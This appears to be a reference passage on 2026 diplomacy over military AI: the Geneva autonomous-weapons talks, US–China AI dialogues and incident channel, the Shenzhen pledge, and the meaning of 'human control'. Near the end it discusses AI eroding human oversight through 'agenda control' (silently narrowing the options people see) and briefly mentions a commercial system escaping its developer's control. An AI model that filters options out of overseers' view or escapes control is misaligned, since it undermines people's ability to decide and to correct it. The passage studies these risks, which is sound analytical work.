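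The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia delayed the start of the conference by objecting to the agenda, and Washington proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines. The American proposal is hard to reconcile with the US refusal to sign voluntary guidelines at A Coruña, unless its main aim was to put off a treaty.

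After a night of bargaining over a few words, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, again without deciding whether it will be binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the same result as a softened agreement to extend discussions for two more years. Both descriptions are accurate, since governments now have a deadline for a text but the main military powers have not accepted that it should bind them.

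The RAND team's forecast that no treaty was near has therefore held for the eight years since it finished its research, and, as it expected, because states with advanced militaries opposed one. The consensus rule made this a fairly safe forecast. Support for binding rules has grown a great deal since April 2018, when campaigners counted 26 states in favor of a ban, though a ban is not quite the same as a "binding instrument." The agreement on a definition suggests that definitions were never the main obstacle, since the United States and Russia still opposed a binding mandate after that agreement.

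Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate without the governments that object, as other states did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials told Reuters states should consider this. It would probably produce a treaty sooner, but China, Russia and the United States all stayed out of those bans, so such a treaty would probably start without the three countries whose weapons Boudreaux was writing about.

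## US–China talks on military AI from 2023 to 2026

Direct talks between American and Chinese officials about AI are a better test of Boudreaux's premise that rivals will cooperate on risks they share. In three years, the talks produced one sentence about nuclear weapons, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and, according only to an American official, a pledge about military decisions.

### From San Francisco to Lima

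Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco in November 2023. Despite rumors of an agreement on AI, they promised only to form a working group. The following April, CNAS (2024) found that the governments had made little progress in deciding what the group would be.

Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk, while Beijing treated them, much like earlier climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship. This complicates Boudreaux's premise, because a government that wants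 a steadier relationship gets much of what it wants from the meeting itself, whether or not any weapon becomes safer.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the American summary of the meeting. The agreement was a political commitment with no provision for checking compliance. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had until then resisted making such a declaration in public. Two months earlier, China had declined to adopt the Seoul Blueprint, which contained a similar clause. Since China accepted the wording in Lima, its objection in Seoul was probably to the forum or to the rest of the text.

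Neither government gave up anything by making the promise in Lima. The United States had already made it with Britain and France, and neither Washington nor Beijing had said it wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. The agreement shows that the two governments can admit to a common fear, which is part of what Boudreaux predicted.

Biden stressed at the meeting that open lines of communication were vital, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a briefing by his national security adviser. The Geneva channel still lapsed when the administration changed in January 2025. The annual meetings of naval officers under the Incidents at Sea agreement depended less on who was president.

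### The incident channel of September 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks between their governments, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side. Expectations were low. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Reuters that the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

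Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in September at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of consultations on trade.

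Xi then made a state visit to Washington. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue, with a further exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced both but called the technology "super intelligence". It said the leaders had agreed on this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though the Chinese list uses "AI". The difference in wording is harmless in itself, but an alert channel requires both sides to agree on what counts as an incident.

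Much else about the channel was still unclear in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent described it as a way for each side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That description seems to fit a commercial system that has escaped its developer's control better than a naval drone that has rammed a foreign ship.

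A collision would fit better under a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries agreed in September to conclude "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement announcing it as "light on details". The governments have therefore put AI on one track, under a finance minister, and military crises on another. The weapons that worried Boudreaux fall under both tracks, and neither government has said which would deal with them.

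One part of the plan does resemble Boudreaux's proposal on testing standards. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. However, Bessent was talking about models in general, not the military systems that Boudreaux meant.

### The Shenzhen pledge

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

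China's account, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which the article presents as his own view. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge Bessent described would work.

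Bessent may have accurately described an oral understanding that one side preferred not to publish, or he may have read too much into a general remark by Xi. Nobody outside the room can tell which, so the Shenzhen pledge is weaker evidence of cooperation than the Lima sentence, although it would cover far more if both governments confirmed it. They will have a chance to do so in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

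### Unofficial talks

Track 2 dialogue, meaning talks between unofficial experts from rival countries, proved more durable than official talks. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing run the best-known one on AI and national security. By January 2025 it had held 11 rounds in just over five years, according to the head of the American delegation (Brookings, 2025). The teams met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic, and kept meeting through two US administrations.

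Early on, participants could not be sure what the other side meant by basic terms, so the two teams built a glossary. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security", and a promise to cooperate on one is very different from a promise to cooperate on the other. The definition of a single term had already mattered a great deal in 2018, when China defined autonomous weapons narrowly.

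The teams defined their differences but did not resolve them. *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026, presented an American and a Chinese perspective on what the two governments could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security.

The Tsinghua center and some American analysts also differ on where official talks should begin. Tsinghua CISS proposes starting with misuse by non-state groups, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI. CNAS (2026) calls military AI "the most tractable issue", because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. The Chinese proposal is probably easier, since neither government has to reveal anything about its own weapons, and it matches the RAND team's advice to begin with keeping such weapons from terrorists. But it would do little to prevent an accident between the two militaries.

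In September 2026, experts from a US–China dialogue urged both governments to prepare for an accident in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In their scenario, leaders have minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked them.

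An incident channel would be most valuable in this case because Beijing could use it to tell Washington that the system was Chinese but that nobody had ordered the operation. But a government that had ordered an attack would have every reason to send the same message. Washington would be more likely to believe it if the two sides had already used the channel honestly for smaller incidents, which is a good reason to start using it before a crisis.

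### Whether confidence-building can work

Lonergan, an American scholar of international security, treats the new dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures and argues that critics should not judge them as arms control. The dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between the countries, and they include no enforcement or verification.

Lonergan thinks each government faces a tradeoff. Both are competing hard for the large military advantages AI promises, but they also worry about its risks, above all in decisions about nuclear weapons. A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a possible danger to the regime and the Communist Party, which fits Boudreaux's claim that authoritarian governments have their own reasons to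 fear systems they cannot control. Lonergan thinks that the Cold War record can help in judging the prospects, but that today's rivalry and the nature of AI bring new difficulties and opportunities.

One difficulty is that an autonomous vessel can start a crisis without malfunctioning. It follows its programming even when the situation has changed and its commander would want something else, so better testing alone would not remove the danger. A human crew in disputed waters, by contrast, can understand an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an example from CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021).

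CNAS proposed standards for sharing information and giving notice about military AI systems. It describes confidence-building measures as relying on transparency, notification and monitoring. The channel announced in September 2026 offers only notification, and apparently only after something has gone wrong. Under a fuller arrangement, a navy might give advance notice that it was sending autonomous vessels into an area, so the other side would not mistake a programmed maneuver for a deliberate threat.

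In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They say such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But the precedent also supports the sceptics, because China broke off contact when tension was high and a collision would have been most dangerous. It canceled a meeting under the agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until April 2024.

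Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and "autonomous military escalation". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* replies that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. It recommends regular contact between technical experts in the two governments, without bargaining over concessions. Such contact would be worth having, but less than the American and Soviet navies achieved in 1972.

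The Chinese view of American motives is another obstacle. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Chinese expert who warns that "AI security" should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", yet in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official in Beijing could reasonably suspect that the United States will use safety talks to justify more restrictions.

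By 2026, Chinese officials had also expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint. Boudreaux had been responding to the opposite concern, from Americans who feared that their country was more scrupulous than its rivals.

Cooperation is still possible. The Center for American Progress argues that the talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust, which is essentially Boudreaux's position. Nuclear weapons may be the most promising subject, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests, even though New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. But the record so far supports a narrower premise than Boudreaux's. The two governments have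 cooperated on shared risks when they had to give up almost nothing, and they have not yet accepted a measure that would require either to change how it builds or uses a weapon.

### What counts as human control

Even a written and sincere pledge would leave open what "human control" means. Officials have used several phrases for it since 2024, and these would apply very differently to the anti-radar missile from the RAND interviews. A person launches that missile, but it picks its own targets after the radio link fails.

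| Wording | Source | Would it forbid the missile to pick its own target? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Biden and Xi, 2024 | No, the missile is not nuclear |
| Humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Bessent, 2026 | Perhaps, if choosing a target is a decision and launching the missile does not count as involvement |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" | Bessent, 2026 | Probably not, since one strike is hardly major |
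| AI "always remains under human control" | Xi, 2026 | Unclear, because Xi did not define control or mention weapons |

Bessent used the second and third phrases in the same sentence, although the second covers every military decision and the third only major ones.

Cases in which a person does make the final decision are harder. Boudreaux has worked on this problem with Alvin Moon, a mathematician at RAND, though not in connection with China. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview RAND published in June 2026, he explains three ways people could lose agency, by which he means the capacity to set goals and pursue them. A machine can make a decision for them, or AI systems can in effect become voting members of the group that decides. In the third and subtler way, "agenda control", the AI casts no vote but selects the options people see, and they never learn what it left out.

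Boudreaux and Moon's model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. They add AI systems to the group and track how many humans and how many machines belong to the "decisive coalitions", roughly the sets of members who can settle the outcome. Because each act of delegation may be sensible on its own, Boudreaux recommends watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions the AI handles.

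The interview appeared five months before Shenzhen and concerns society in general. This reference applies the interview's warning signs to the US–China pledge, and that application should not be attributed to Boudreaux or Moon.

Time is the easiest sign to apply. The South China Morning Post reports that the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyze data and recommend potential operations in the 2026 war with Iran. If a system of this kind helped an army strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the average would be less than a minute and a half per target. That average would not show how long anyone took, because many officers would work at once and they might have studied some targets long before. But a military could meet Bessent's standard of involvement by having an officer approve each strike in a few seconds.

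The override rate is harder to interpret. If officers reject one recommendation in a thousand, the software may be excellent, or the officers may have stopped checking. A military could find out which by inserting deliberate mistakes into the recommendations during exercises and counting how many the officers catch. This test would not detect agenda control, because officers can only reject targets on the list and would not know if the software had left out a less dangerous way to achieve the same aim.

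The same problem affects the Lima sentence. A president who alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons still relies on reports that an attack is under way. If AI produces the warning and drafts the possible responses, a human makes the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, but chooses from options that software has narrowed down within minutes.

AI's authority can also grow without anyone breaking a promise. A system that first sorts drone video may later rank targets and then match weapons to them, with a person approving the result at every stage. Boudreaux and Moon are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model affects human decision-making before an organization relies on it. Boudreaux warns that people who depend on AI for long enough may lose the skill to take decisions back, so an audit would be most useful early.
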